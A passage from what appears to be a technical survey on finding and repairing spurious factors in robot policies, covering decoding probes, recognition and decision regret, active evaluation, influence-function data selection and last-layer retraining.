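Lin and colleagues propose training on language and movement before adding images. They cut 9,560 existing demonstrations into short segments, paired each with a simple instruction, kept the 33,116 segments that passed a human check, and removed the images. After training on these, the policy moved towards the instructed side in 99 percent of cases without an image, and in 95 percent when the robot's position readings came from an opposite movement. They didn't repeat the test with a conflicting image, on which the original policy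 had done worst.

Indirect evidence suggests that the remedy helps once the images are back. On three real tasks in which only the instruction identified the target, policies that started with this training succeeded in 81.7 percent of attempts after fine-tuning. Policies that started with the same segments and their images succeeded in 48.3 percent, and policies that started with neither succeeded in 38.3 percent. Each figure comes from 60 attempts.

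An agent may be right not to react to a change. Two instructions may require the same initial reach across the table, so it's better to compare whole attempts than single movements. The test can also give an ambiguous result if changing one factor changes another. For example, raising a block under a fixed lamp enlarges its shadow, so an arm that responds might be using the block's height or the shadow.

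### Decoding the factor from the representation

If an agent doesn't respond to a block's height, its representation may still contain the height. Researchers can help test this by training a decoder, similar to the probes described earlier, to predict the height from the output of the agent's unchanged encoder. They then score the decoder on images that weren't used to train it.

A good decoder score shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. For example, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 encoded object names but mostly didn't act on them. The decoder is a new network trained for this purpose, and the policy may use the same numbers quite differently.

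*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* reports both how closely a learned code tracks an object's position and how well a policy can use that code to control the position. In the three-object scene, one number in the weakly supervised code had a correlation of 0.96 with the target object's x-position. Lee and colleagues gave the trained policy a range of values for that number as goals and recorded where the object ended up. The correlation between the goal and the final x-position was 0.78, which shows that a number can track a position closely without giving equally close control over it.

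A poor decoding score is harder to interpret. In the autoencoder's code for the same scene, the best single correlation with the object's x-position was only 0.12, but several numbers together might have held more. If the numbers in a code are uncorrelated with one another, the share of variance that a linear decoder can recover is the sum of their squared correlations with the factor. With four numbers and a highest correlation of 0.12, the share is at most

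4 × 0.12² ≈ 0.06.

A linear decoder could therefore have recovered about 6 percent of the variance in position at best. (The numbers in such a code are only roughly uncorrelated, and 0.12 is an average over five training runs that varied a lot, so some of the codes may have held more.)

A nonlinear decoder might have done much better. Suppose a code stores the positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 2, 4, 1 and 3. The correlation between position and code is zero, yet a lookup table with four entries recovers every position. It's worth trying a larger decoder with more images before concluding that information is lost. If that decoder also failed, loss would be more likely, but the failure would not prove it.

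The problem with larger decoders is that they are better at inferring one factor from another. If the gripper in the test images is raised only when it holds the block, a decoder can predict the block's height from the gripper alone. Adding images with a raised, empty gripper would expose this.

Decoding is most useful together with the test that changes one factor.

| Decoder recovers the factor | Behaviour changes with the factor | Likely explanation |
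|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent uses the information |
| Yes | No | The information is unused, or the decoder inferred it from another factor |
| No | No | The information is lost, or the decoder is too weak |
| No | Yes | The decoder is too weak, or the agent responds to something that changed along with the factor |

### Failing to see and failing to decide

A decoder predicts a factor that someone has chosen. It can't show how much the missing information costs the agent, or whether something nobody thought of is missing too. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure the cost in reward instead. They divide an agent into a recognition policy ρ, which is the encoder, and a decision policy π, which chooses actions from the encoder's output. V(ρ, π) is the total reward the pair can expect.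 For an agent with encoder ρ₀ and decision policy π₀, the two regrets are

recognition regret = max V(ρ, π) over all ρ and π − max V(ρ₀, π) over all π,

decision regret = max V(ρ₀, π) over all π − V(ρ₀, π₀).

Suppose the best possible agent would earn 10, the best agent with this encoder would earn 4, and the actual agent earns 3. The recognition regret is 6 and the decision regret is 1, so improving the decision policy alone could gain at most 1 point. The two regrets always add up to the total shortfall.

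Nobody knows the best possible decision policy, so Hüyük and colleagues use training to find one. Retraining the decision policy in the agent's original environment would probably produce much the same policy, so they use a second environment where the agent does badly. They keep the encoder fixed and retrain only the decision policy, and the gain in reward estimates the decision regret. Retraining the encoder too gives a further gain, which estimates the recognition regret.

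They first checked the method on faults they had created. Forcing an agent to take random actions some of the time produced mostly decision regret, and hiding random parts of the image produced mostly recognition regret, as expected.

In the main example from Hüyük and colleagues, an agent in a small maze has to pick up a key and unlock a door to reach its goal. During training, the key and door are red when the door is at the north end of a wall, green when it is in the centre and blue when it is at the south end, so colour alone reveals the way. In the test mazes everything is grey. They compared an agent trained on the full images with two agents trained on altered ones. One agent's images had grey keys and doors from the start. The other's had false doors of the same colour as the real one, so that only the colour revealed the real door's location. The table shows the agents' average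 regrets, where the largest possible regret is 1.

| Training images | Regret in training mazes | Regret in grey mazes | Recognition part | Decision part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.002 | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Colours hidden | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Door location hidden | 0.070 | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |

The first and third agents did about equally badly in the grey mazes, but for different reasons. The encoder trained on unaltered images captured much of what the agent needed, and retraining the decision policy recovered most of the loss. The encoder trained with false doors had mainly learned colour, so it gave a new decision policy little useful information. Hüyük and colleagues call the first kind of representation over-specific, because it keeps irrelevant features alongside the needed ones, and the second kind under-specific. The results varied considerably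 between runs. For unaltered images, the recognition part was 0.264 with a spread of 0.388, so a single run could easily suggest the wrong cause.

The same contrast appeared in the video game Pong. The game was made fully predictable and a frame counter was added to the screen, so that an agent could play by the counter alone. An agent that received only the counter did well in training but failed from new starting positions, with a recognition regret of 0.737 and a decision regret of 0.217. Another agent received no counter but saw decorative images next to the game. It failed when the decorations changed, and decision regret made up 0.641 of its total regret of 0.642.

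High decision regret doesn't by itself show that an agent has a blind spot. In the maze with unaltered images, the decision policy may have used colour and ignored the door's location, or it may have used both and been confused by a grey door, which it had never encountered. Showing the agent a blue north door would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that heads south is following the colour.

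Separating recognition regret from decision regret can still help someone avoid an unhelpful fix. The agent with unaltered images had too many irrelevant features. Shrinking its 64-channel representation to remove them lowered decision regret, but the encoder then kept colour at the expense of the door's location, so recognition regret rose and the total didn't improve. Recognition regret rose only slightly down to 16 channels, so Hüyük and colleagues suggest stopping there and dealing with the irrelevant features in another way.

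The main drawback is retraining, which is quick in a small maze but may take a lot of time on a real robot. The estimates also depend on how well the retraining works. If the new decision policy learns poorly from a good encoder, the shortfall counts as recognition regret and is wrongly attributed to the encoder.

### Choosing which combinations to test

All of these tests require someone to decide which situations to try. Testing each factor separately isn't enough to find a shortcut. Suppose a robot arm reaches left when the lamp is on and right when it's off, wherever the block is. The arm succeeds when the lamp matches the block's position, as it did in training, and fails when it doesn't.

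| | Block on the left | Block on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | Succeeds | Fails |
| Lamp off | Fails | Succeeds |

If all four combinations of lamp state and table side are equally common in the test, the success rate is 50 percent whether the lamp is on or off, and 50 percent for each side of the table. Averages for single factors therefore show no effect, and the shortcut is visible only when success is measured separately for each combination.

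The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with two values each have 1,024 combinations, although six well-chosen tests are enough to include every combination of values for every pair of factors. These tests can catch a fault that always appears, but robots also fail by chance, and one attempt per situation can't distinguish a consistent fault from a chance failure.

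Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, choose each test based on earlier results. They fine-tuned π0 to pick up a block, set a cup upright, and take the lid off a pot and put a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the table height (three levels) and the camera viewpoint (three options). This gave 2,331 combinations over the three tasks, after they excluded arrangements that the arm couldn't reach or where objects would overlap. They tested every combination, at about a minute each and nearly 39 hours in total, to have complete results for comparison.

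The method first tests 30 combinations chosen at random. A statistical model then predicts the robot's score for every other combination and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The next test uses the combination expected to give the most information, and the model updates after each result. Scores run from 0 for complete failure to 6 for placing the block in the pot, with partial progress in between, so each test gives more information than a pass or fail would.

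One of the models they tried, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar combinations have similar scores. It measures the similarity of combinations x and x′ as

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²),

where xᵢ is the value of factor i. The model learns a separate length ℓᵢ for each factor. A short length means that the score changes quickly with that factor, so the model needs tests at many of its values. With a long one, a few are enough.

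Liao and colleagues' best method overall used a group of neural networks and tested the combination on which the networks were each fairly confident but disagreed most. They simulated the selection by drawing from their complete results. With a limit of 100 tests per task, this method typically matched the accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer tests. Its results also varied less from one run to the next, which is useful because most people have the resources to evaluate a robot only once.

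The robot's score depended most on the object's position, less on the camera viewpoint and least on the table height. Liao and colleagues caution that this ranking depends on how much they changed each factor. They placed the object about 6 inches from familiar positions, moved the camera about 2.5 feet and changed the table height by only one inch.

The size of a factor's effect on an agent's score can be misleading when the aim is to find blind spots. A robot arm that ignores the block's position always reaches for the same place, so it succeeds when the block is there and fails when it is elsewhere, which makes its score depend strongly on position. An arm that handles every position well has a score that hardly changes. A map of scores shows where to look, but someone then has to check what the arm did in the failed attempts, for instance whether it reached for a spot where the block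 had often been in training.

In these experiments, the effect of changing two factors together was roughly the sum of their separate effects. This may not hold for a shortcut like the one with the lamp, where the effect depends entirely on the combination. If someone suspects such a shortcut, it makes sense to replace some of the 30 random starting tests with combinations that break the correlation in the training data. If the agent repeatedly fails on a combination, the tester can then try to trace the failure to particular training examples. The method can't reveal a factor that nobody listed, and if the lamp stays on in all 2,331 tests, they won't show what happens when it's off.

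## Searching for spurious factors automatically

In *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*, Lee and colleagues left the automatic discovery of spurious labels to future work. A program for this would have to propose factors that might be spurious, score each one by whether it helps or harms the agent, and then test the suspect ones by changing them and checking what the agent does.

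Recorded actions alone can't in general reveal which factors are spurious, but a working agent provides evidence that a fixed dataset lacks. Its actions show which things it can change, its rewards indicate whether an input was useful, and researchers can trace its failures in particular situations back to training examples.

### Proposing factors that the agent can change

One way to find candidate factors is to look at what the agent's actions affect. Lee and colleagues note that early attempts to learn factors this way proved difficult to scale. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) describes a newer method that learns such factors from images, without labels.

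The method compares what happens after an action a with what happens when the agent does nothing, written a₀. Let x be the current image, x′ the next one, s the true state and sⱼ′ the next value of factor j. If a affects only factor j, then

T(x′ | x, a) / T(x′ | x, a₀) = T(sⱼ′ | s, a) / T(sⱼ′ | s, a₀),

where T is the probability of what comes next. All the other factors cancel because they behave the same way with or without the action.

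Suppose a robot arm's "raise" action lifts the block with probability 0.9, and the block rises with probability 0.01 if the arm does nothing. The room gets brighter with probability 0.2 either way. For a next image with a higher block and a brighter room, the ratio is (0.9 × 0.2)/(0.01 × 0.2) = 90. If the block rises but the room doesn't get brighter, the ratio is (0.9 × 0.8)/(0.01 × 0.8), which is also 90, so the ratio depends only on the block.

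Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the method trains classifiers to distinguish the results of each action from the results of doing nothing. The classifiers' outputs estimate the ratios, and the method learns a code in which each component contributes its own term. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that the code recovers every controllable factor, up to its order and scale, if the image determines the state, each factor has an action that clearly changes it, and each action's effect appears in only one component of the code. They conjecture that training the classifiers encourages the last condition.

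They tested the method in three small simulated worlds. In the hardest, DoorKey, an agent has to fetch a key and open a door. The average score was 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match between components and factors. Without the classifiers that compare actions, the score was 0.51, but the five training runs varied enough that this difference could be due to chance.

DoorKey also shows that the approach can miss factors the agent needs to know but can't control. The door's position changes between attempts, and the agent has to know it to reach the door, but no action moves the door. The method failed to recover the door's vertical position as a separate factor. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues say that it didn't need to, since their aim was to find controllable factors, and they acknowledge that some relevant factors can't be controlled.

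A search for spurious factors therefore can't assume that everything the agent is unable to change is irrelevant. A self-driving car can't change a traffic light, but it has to stop when the light is red. Conversely, a robot arm can move its own shadow, but the shadow usually doesn't matter.

The method may still help with the shadow of a raised block. Under a fixed lamp, every action that changes the block's height also changes the shadow, so the comparison gives no reason to separate the two. A single component for both would at least prevent someone from excluding the shadow and losing information about the height as a result.

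### Proposing factors by comparing images

A vision-language model can name factors that no action affects. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) uses one to label videos for a benchmark. A program shows the model pairs of samples and asks it to describe the differences. A language model then groups the answers into factors, so that "darker hair" and "blonde, not brown" both count as hair colour. The program discards attributes that come up rarely. The vision-language model then lists the possible values of each factor and assigns one to every sample.

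On 100 samples from a collection of videos of people talking, the assigned values matched human annotations as follows.

| Factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex | 1.00 |
| Background | 0.92 |
| Hair colour | 0.84 |
| Hair style | 0.81 |
| Lighting | 0.72 |
| Shirt colour | 0.63 |

Barami and colleagues attribute the low scores for lighting and shirt colour to images that are ambiguous for people too. These figures measure whether the model assigns the right values to the factors it lists, not whether the list is complete. The benchmark also doesn't test whether any factor matters to an agent's task.

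Discarding rare attributes is sensible for a benchmark but risky for a robot. If an obstacle appears in 2 percent of the images, about 4 percent of random image pairs (2 × 0.02 × 0.98) differ in whether they contain it. In 200 comparisons, the model would list the obstacle as a difference about eight times at most, and the program might discard it, even though the obstacle changes the correct movement whenever it is present.

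Comparing images also misses anything that never varies in the dataset, such as a group of cubes that always stands in the same place, and anything a camera can't detect, such as the weight of a closed box. The model would probably also list "height of the block" and "size of the shadow" as two factors, even if they always change together. Barami and colleagues let users add factors that the model left out, but this helps only if someone notices the omission.

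### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

Scoring can start from the agent's failures, before anyone has listed the factors. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each demonstration helps or harms a robot's success. It uses influence functions, which predict how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less.

Let θ be the policy's parameters after training, which minimise the average loss over n demonstrations. Now give demonstration ξ a small extra weight ε. The minimum shifts, and for small ε the parameters change at the rate

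dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ),

where ∇ℓ(ξ) is the gradient of the loss on that demonstration and H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total loss curves around the minimum. If the loss curves steeply, the other demonstrations hold the parameters in place and ξ has little effect. Let J be the policy's expected return when it controls the robot. The influence of ξ on J is then

Ψ(ξ) = dJ/dε = −∇Jᵀ H⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ).

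Removing a demonstration amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in J is −Ψ(ξ)/n.

For example, suppose a policy consists of a single number, the height to which it lifts a block. Four demonstrations lift the block to 10, 10, 10 and 30 centimetres. If the loss is half the squared error, training gives the average, 15 centimetres, and H is 1. The best height is 10 centimetres, and J is minus the squared distance from it, so the trained policy's J is −25.

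For the 30-centimetre demonstration, ∇J is −10 and ∇ℓ is 15 − 30 = −15, so Ψ = −150. The predicted improvement from removing this demonstration is 150/4 = 37.5. The table compares the predicted improvements with those that retraining would give.

| Demonstration removed | Predicted change in J | Actual change in J |
|---|---|---|
| The 30-centimetre one | +37.5 | +25 |
| One of the 10-centimetre ones | −12.5 | −19.4 |

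The sizes are wrong, but the order and the signs are right, which is enough to decide which demonstration to drop.

On a real robot, ∇J isn't available directly because it depends on how the world responds to the robot. Agia and colleagues estimate it from trial runs, called rollouts, using a standard result from reinforcement learning:

∇J = E[R(τ) Σ ∇log π(a′ | s′)].

Here R(τ) is 1 if rollout τ succeeded and −1 if it failed, and the sum covers every action a′ in the rollout. With this substituted into the formula for Ψ, a demonstration scores badly if it made the actions in failed rollouts more likely, and well if it did the same for successful ones.

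Diffusion policies don't provide log π in a convenient form. The policy's training loss is the obvious replacement, but it worked poorly because the demonstrations it picked out rarely resembled the situations in the rollouts. Agia and colleagues therefore use a quantity based on the size of the noise that the network predicts. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, but large networks seldom reach one exactly. The best way to judge the scores is therefore to retrain the robot and test it.

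### The bookshelf test

Agia and colleagues built a task in which background colour was a spurious factor. A robot arm had to take a particular book from a shelf, pulling it out vertically if another book was stacked on top and horizontally if not. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of the two movements, but horizontal pulls appeared more often with a white background and vertical pulls with another colour. In the tests, the background was always white.

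The original policy succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44 percent). It often pulled horizontally when there was a book on top, and that book fell. With demonstrations chosen by CUPID, the policy succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84 percent), an improvement that is hard to attribute to chance. CUPID had given low scores to demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background, and removing many of them weakened the link between white backgrounds and horizontal pulls.

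Demo-SCORE, an earlier method, trains classifiers to distinguish situations in successful and failed rollouts. It appears to have attributed the failures to the stacked book, which distinguished them from the successes, whereas the background was white in every rollout. But removing demonstrations that resemble the failures would remove examples of the vertical pull, which the robot needed. CUPID avoids this because it compares the robot's wrong movements with the demonstrations that encouraged them.

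In another test, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf, and twice as many demonstrations slid the bin as picked it up. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, a change no image would show, so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the bin, so it failed every time. The researchers couldn't apply Demo-SCORE, which needs successes as well as failures. CUPID needs only one or the other, and policies trained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of trials.

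For real robots, 25 rollouts were enough to rank the demonstrations. In simulation, the ranking settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on two simpler tasks and 50 to 100 on a two-arm task. The choice of rollouts matters as much as their number. Agia and colleagues tested the bookshelf robot with the white background because they knew this would expose the shortcut. Rollouts with the same mixture of backgrounds as the demonstrations would presumably have produced fewer failures to learn from.

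CUPID produces a ranked list of demonstrations but doesn't name the spurious factor either. Agia and colleagues could describe the harmful demonstrations as "horizontal pulls with a white background" because they had designed the task. They leave it to future work to find out what influential demonstrations have in common.

A bad score also doesn't prove that a demonstration contains a shortcut. In a rope-tying task, CUPID mostly removed clumsy demonstrations. In a simulated task called Square, removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse, so the scores were of little use.

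### Influence functions for large policies

Estimating influence with CUPID takes about as much compute as training the policy. The policies in its main experiments were small, and applying the same method directly to a vision-language-action model would take far more compute. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation for π0, which has 3.3 billion parameters, from roughly 8,055 GPU-hours to 26 for 50 tasks and about 560,000 time steps.

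Most of the saving comes from how ATHENA compresses gradients. In a linear layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the gradient for one example has a million entries, but each entry is the product of one of 1,000 inputs and one of 1,000 errors. ATHENA compresses the list of inputs and the list of errors before multiplying them, so it never has to store the million entries. It also approximates the Hessian by keeping only the directions in which the compressed gradients vary most.

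With 50 tasks, a single ranking of demonstrations can heavily favor some tasks over others. In a test with six real-robot tasks and 120 demonstrations each, a single ranking kept 115 demonstrations of picking fruit but only 13 of stacking bowls. ATHENA ranks each demonstration by its effect on its own task and again by its effect on the other tasks, then multiplies the two scores. This gave a much more even selection across tasks.

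The table shows the average success rates for π0 on the 50 simulated tasks, in ordinary scenes and in scenes with randomised conditions.

| Demonstrations removed | Ordinary scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 15.4% |
| 10 percent | 44.7% | 17.7% |
| 50 percent | 43.4% | 17.3% |

On the six real tasks, removing a third of the demonstrations raised success from 60.0 to 68.0 percent. With 150 trials per policy, that gain could be due to chance. A random selection of the same size reached only 50.0 percent, which is stronger evidence that the scores identify useful demonstrations.

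One real task, returning a box, contained a shortcut. Half the demonstrations had a dark tablecloth, distracting objects and no obstacle, and the robot dragged the box. A third had a light tablecloth, an obstacle and no distracting objects, and the robot lifted the box across. The remaining sixth had both distracting objects and an obstacle, and the robot again lifted it.

A policy that drags the box whenever it detects distracting objects would match five sixths of these demonstrations but hit the obstacle in the rest. ATHENA increased the share of demonstrations that had both distracting objects and an obstacle, and the success rate rose from 52 to 74 percent. Xu and colleagues could do this only because the dataset already contained some such demonstrations.

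### Scoring factors by retraining

The direct way to score a factor is to train one agent with it and another without it, then compare their returns. Lee and colleagues' pushing scene, with three objects and changing lights, had nine labelled factors. Training one agent that receives none of them, and one more for each factor restored on its own, takes 10 runs, while trying every subset takes 2⁹ = 512.

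Agia and colleagues needed about 15 hours on two graphics cards to fine-tune π0 for one task. At that rate, 10 runs would take about six days, and 512 runs would take 320 days. Testing each agent in 25 robot trials would add 250 trials for 10 runs and 12,800 for 512.

Twenty-five trials also leave a lot of room for luck. If all nine agents with a restored factor had a true success rate of 50 percent, the best would still score about 65 percent on average, and whoever ran the search would probably conclude that the factor restored in that agent was useful. With 400 trials per agent, the best would score about 54 percent on average, so it's worth retesting the winner before relying on the result.

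Testing one factor at a time can also fail when factors overlap or work together. In the first example below, an arm must reach high or low depending on the height of a block, and the lamp is fixed, so the shadow's size reveals the height. In the second, the arm must press one button if the block has the colour named in the instruction and another button if it doesn't. The block has one of two equally common colours, and the instruction names each equally often.

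| Factors the agent receives | Block height and shadow size | Block colour and named colour |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| The first only | 100% | 50% |
| The second only | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

In the first example, an engineer who starts with both factors and removes one at a time finds that neither removal does any harm. If the engineer then removes both, success falls to 50 percent. In the second example, an engineer who starts with neither factor and restores one at a time sees no benefit from either, although the agent needs both.

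A better approach for these two examples is to start with all the factors, remove the least useful one, and retest the rest before removing another. Once the shadow is gone, removing the height lowers performance by 50 percentage points, so the height stays. This takes at most 1 + 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 46 runs for nine factors, but it requires an agent that learns well with all nine, which may take a lot of data.

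The search could just as well remove the height and keep the shadow. Either one gives the same return while the lamp stays in place, so someone has to move the lamp and test again to break the tie. In general, a shortcut will look useful if returns are measured where the correlation holds.

Influence functions have a similar problem with overlapping demonstrations, because CUPID adds up individual scores and ignores how demonstrations interact. In the example with four lifts, CUPID predicts that removing two of the 10-centimetre demonstrations would change the policy's score by twice −12.5, or −25, but the score would actually fall by 75, because the 30-centimetre demonstration would then make up half the data.

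Data augmentation can reduce the compute needed to search for factors that an agent can safely ignore. A single agent can train with several image alterations in turn, while a bandit algorithm shifts the training towards those that lead to higher returns but still tries the others. This takes one training run instead of 46. However, the effect of each alteration depends on what the agent has already learned from the others, which makes the scores harder to interpret. The returns also won't fall when an alteration hides a factor needed only for later tasks.

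### Confirming a suspicion

A low influence score or a drop in return suggests a cause, but changing the suspected factor tests it more directly. In the bookshelf example, someone could put the same stacked books in front of a white background and then a dark one. If the robot pulls horizontally only with the white background, the background colour is affecting how it pulls.

Such a comparison is cleaner if nothing else changes. Jiang and colleagues replayed recorded situations with a different object named in the instruction, but kept the same camera images, robot position, and random noise from which the policies generate actions. Any difference in the predicted action then had to come from the instruction. Software can run this kind of test thousands of times, but it's harder to change only the background of a recorded image.

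*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) makes the change inside the policy instead. Its method, MIND, trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the policy's internal activations at any given moment as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each feature is a direction in the activations.

MIND names features using a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a concept's name only if the concept is true almost every time the feature is strongly active, and the feature is active in a large enough share of the cases where the concept is true. The name must also pass this test on recordings that weren't used to choose it.

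To test whether a feature influences the policy's actions, the researchers hold it at a high value while the robot runs. For 12 of 14 movement concepts in OpenVLA, holding one feature high raised the share of movements in the direction the concept names from 0–25 percent to 92–100 percent. Features chosen at random had no such effect.

An earlier study found that at most one in ten features in such policies was general, and the rest responded only to particular scenes or recordings. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result came from averaging all the activations for a camera frame and from relying on people to name the features. They analyse each part of the activations separately and report many features whose names remain accurate in new recordings.

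MIND also uses the named features to warn of failures while the robot runs, and reports which features contributed most to each warning. Suppose a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is on while the one for "gripper near bowl" is off, MIND reports that the policy closed the gripper too early, rather than reporting an error in locating the bowl.

The same approach could help find spurious factors if the list of concepts included things like "dark tablecloth" or "lamp on". If a feature with such a name contributed to many alarms, and holding it at a high value changed the robot's movements, it would be a strong candidate for a spurious factor. But MIND can only give features names from the list, so someone has to think of the possible factors beforehand.

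A factor that influences the agent isn't necessarily spurious. A robot should act differently when a book's position changes, but not when the background does. Someone who knows the task has to judge which factors should matter, or test whether the old movement still succeeds after the change.

### Preparing for an unknown factor

It may be possible to protect an agent from a spurious correlation without finding it first. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic both depend on hidden influences such as the sun and human activity, but brightness doesn't cause traffic. The correlation can therefore break, as when a special event fills the roads at night.

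Ordinary robust reinforcement learning prepares an agent for small changes in how the world responds to its actions. Ding and colleagues instead vary the hidden influence on brightness and traffic, which can change the two together or break the link between them. They look for the policy with the best return under the worst variation within a chosen range. They prove that in some problems with rewards between 0 and 1, this policy's worst-case return exceeds that of the ordinary robust policy by at least T/8, where T is the number of steps. Their practical algorithm also beat the comparison methods on eight driving and manipulation tasks.

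Someone still has to choose the range of variations. The real change may fall outside a range that is too narrow, while a range that is too wide may make the agent perform worse in ordinary conditions because it prepares for changes that never happen. The resulting policy may be safer, but whoever maintains the dataset still doesn't know which factor to fix.

### What still needs a person

| Step | What software can already do | What still needs a person or a new experiment |
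|---|---|---|
| Propose | Find factors that actions change and name visible differences | Add factors that are rare, constant, invisible or beyond the agent's control |
| Score | Rank demonstrations by their estimated effect on success | Choose revealing test situations and work out what the harmful demonstrations share |
| Confirm | Change an instruction or hold an internal feature at a high value | Change the physical scene and decide whether the right action should change too |

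Some of the missing steps look fairly easy to try. A vision-language model could compare the demonstrations that CUPID rates as harmful with those it rates as helpful, and describe the differences. For the bookshelf, the description should mention both the white background and the horizontal pull. It wouldn't establish which of them caused the failures, so a person could then change each one separately on the robot.

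None of the methods above checks weak labels like those Lee and colleagues collected. A direct test would be to remove one column of labels at a time, retrain the encoder and the agent, and check whether the agent's true success improves. In the shadow-size example, removing the shadow column should let the height number follow the block's height again. Lee and colleagues suggest collecting labels while the agent is learning, which would also let people compare images from the agent's failures.

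The largest robot datasets are harder to search for spurious factors. Xing and colleagues don't identify the specific shortcuts that policies learn from datasets like Open X-Embodiment. ATHENA was built for fine-tuning, and Xu and colleagues caution that its influence estimates may not carry over to the more varied data used in pretraining. ATHENA also needs rollouts for every task, which would be impractical for a dataset with well over 100,000 tasks.

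## Restoring information the agent has lost or ignores

When a test shows that an agent doesn't respond to something it needs, the right repair depends on whether the information is lost or only unused. Restoring lost information requires changing whatever removed it, but a much smaller change may be enough if the policy only ignores the information.

### Lost or unused

Suppose a robot arm has to reach high or low depending on the height of a block. Let h be 1 for a high block and −1 for a low one, and let b be 1 for a bright room and −1 for a dark one. In the demonstrations, the block is high exactly when the room is bright.

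If the encoder outputs a single number, u = h + b, then u is always 2 or −2 in the demonstrations and the arm does well. But u is 0 both for a high block in a dark room and for a low block in a bright room, so the height is lost in the cases where the arm needs it.

If the encoder also outputs v = b, the height can still be recovered, because u − v = h. A policy may still use u alone, since that fits every demonstration, and it will then fail in the same situations as the first arm. Here the information is available but unused, so a few examples that break the correlation are enough to teach the policy to subtract v.

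A decoder can distinguish the two cases if its training and test images include all four combinations of height and brightness. Given both u and v, it always recovers the height. Given u alone, it is right 75 percent of the time overall but only guesses when height and brightness disagree, so the mismatched combinations need to be scored separately.

| Condition | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
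| Lost through a mask | The mask deletes the block's height | Correct the mask and retrain whatever used it |
| Lost in the encoder | A "shadow size" column has absorbed the height | Remove or relabel the column, retrain the encoder, then the agent |
| Never recorded | One camera can't distinguish a raised cup from one farther back | Add a side camera or a height sensor, then retrain |
| Unused | The policy follows the lamp although the height is in its input | Change the data, the training objective or the last layers |

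After correcting an encoder, an engineer has to retrain every part that uses its output, because the output values now represent different things. In weakly-supervised control, the agent can reuse its stored attempts with recomputed rewards, but few of them will involve lifting an object, so it will still need to practice lifting.

A new input can introduce a new shortcut, as the brake light did for the driving policy. A reading of the gripper's height gives the block's height only while the arm is holding the block.

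### Retraining the last layer

The best-known evidence that networks often keep information they don't use comes from image classifiers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is the shortcut. The networks' worst-group accuracy was 73.8 percent on ordinary images and 93.7 percent on images of birds against plain grey. A network trained without any birds on the wrong background scored 38.4 percent on ordinary images and 94 percent on grey ones.

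These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they may have learned a lot about birds beforehand. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pairs of pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture that was harder to classify. During training, the digit always matched the right answer. The networks relied on it completely and misclassified every mismatched pair in the worst group. A linear classifier could still identify the lower picture from their final features with high accuracy when that picture was another digit or a piece of clothing.

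It could not do so when the lower picture was a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a 0 or 1. But if the digit was misleading in just 1 percent of the training pairs, the features did contain the information needed to tell cars from trucks. Whether a later repair is possible may therefore depend on a few contradicting examples in the original training data.

The repair, deep feature reweighting, keeps the trained network fixed except for its last layer, which it retrains from scratch on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. The table gives accuracy in percent on Waterbirds, on recognising blond hair (CelebA), on judging whether sentences contradict each other (MultiNLI) and on detecting toxic comments (CivilComments).

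| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they mostly reflect cases where the shortcut works. Any repair that stops a classifier from using the shortcut can be expected to lower these averages somewhat.

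### Where last-layer retraining falls short

Some researchers had reported gains even when the new layer was trained on data as unbalanced as the original. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their measurements didn't support their first explanation, a difference in how networks represent familiar and unfamiliar examples. They then varied the size of the minority groups from 5 to 100 percent of the majority groups, separately for the original training and the retraining, and found that the new layer did clearly better only when its data were more balanced than the original data. Retraining a robot on more recordings from the same sessions is therefore unlikely to help.

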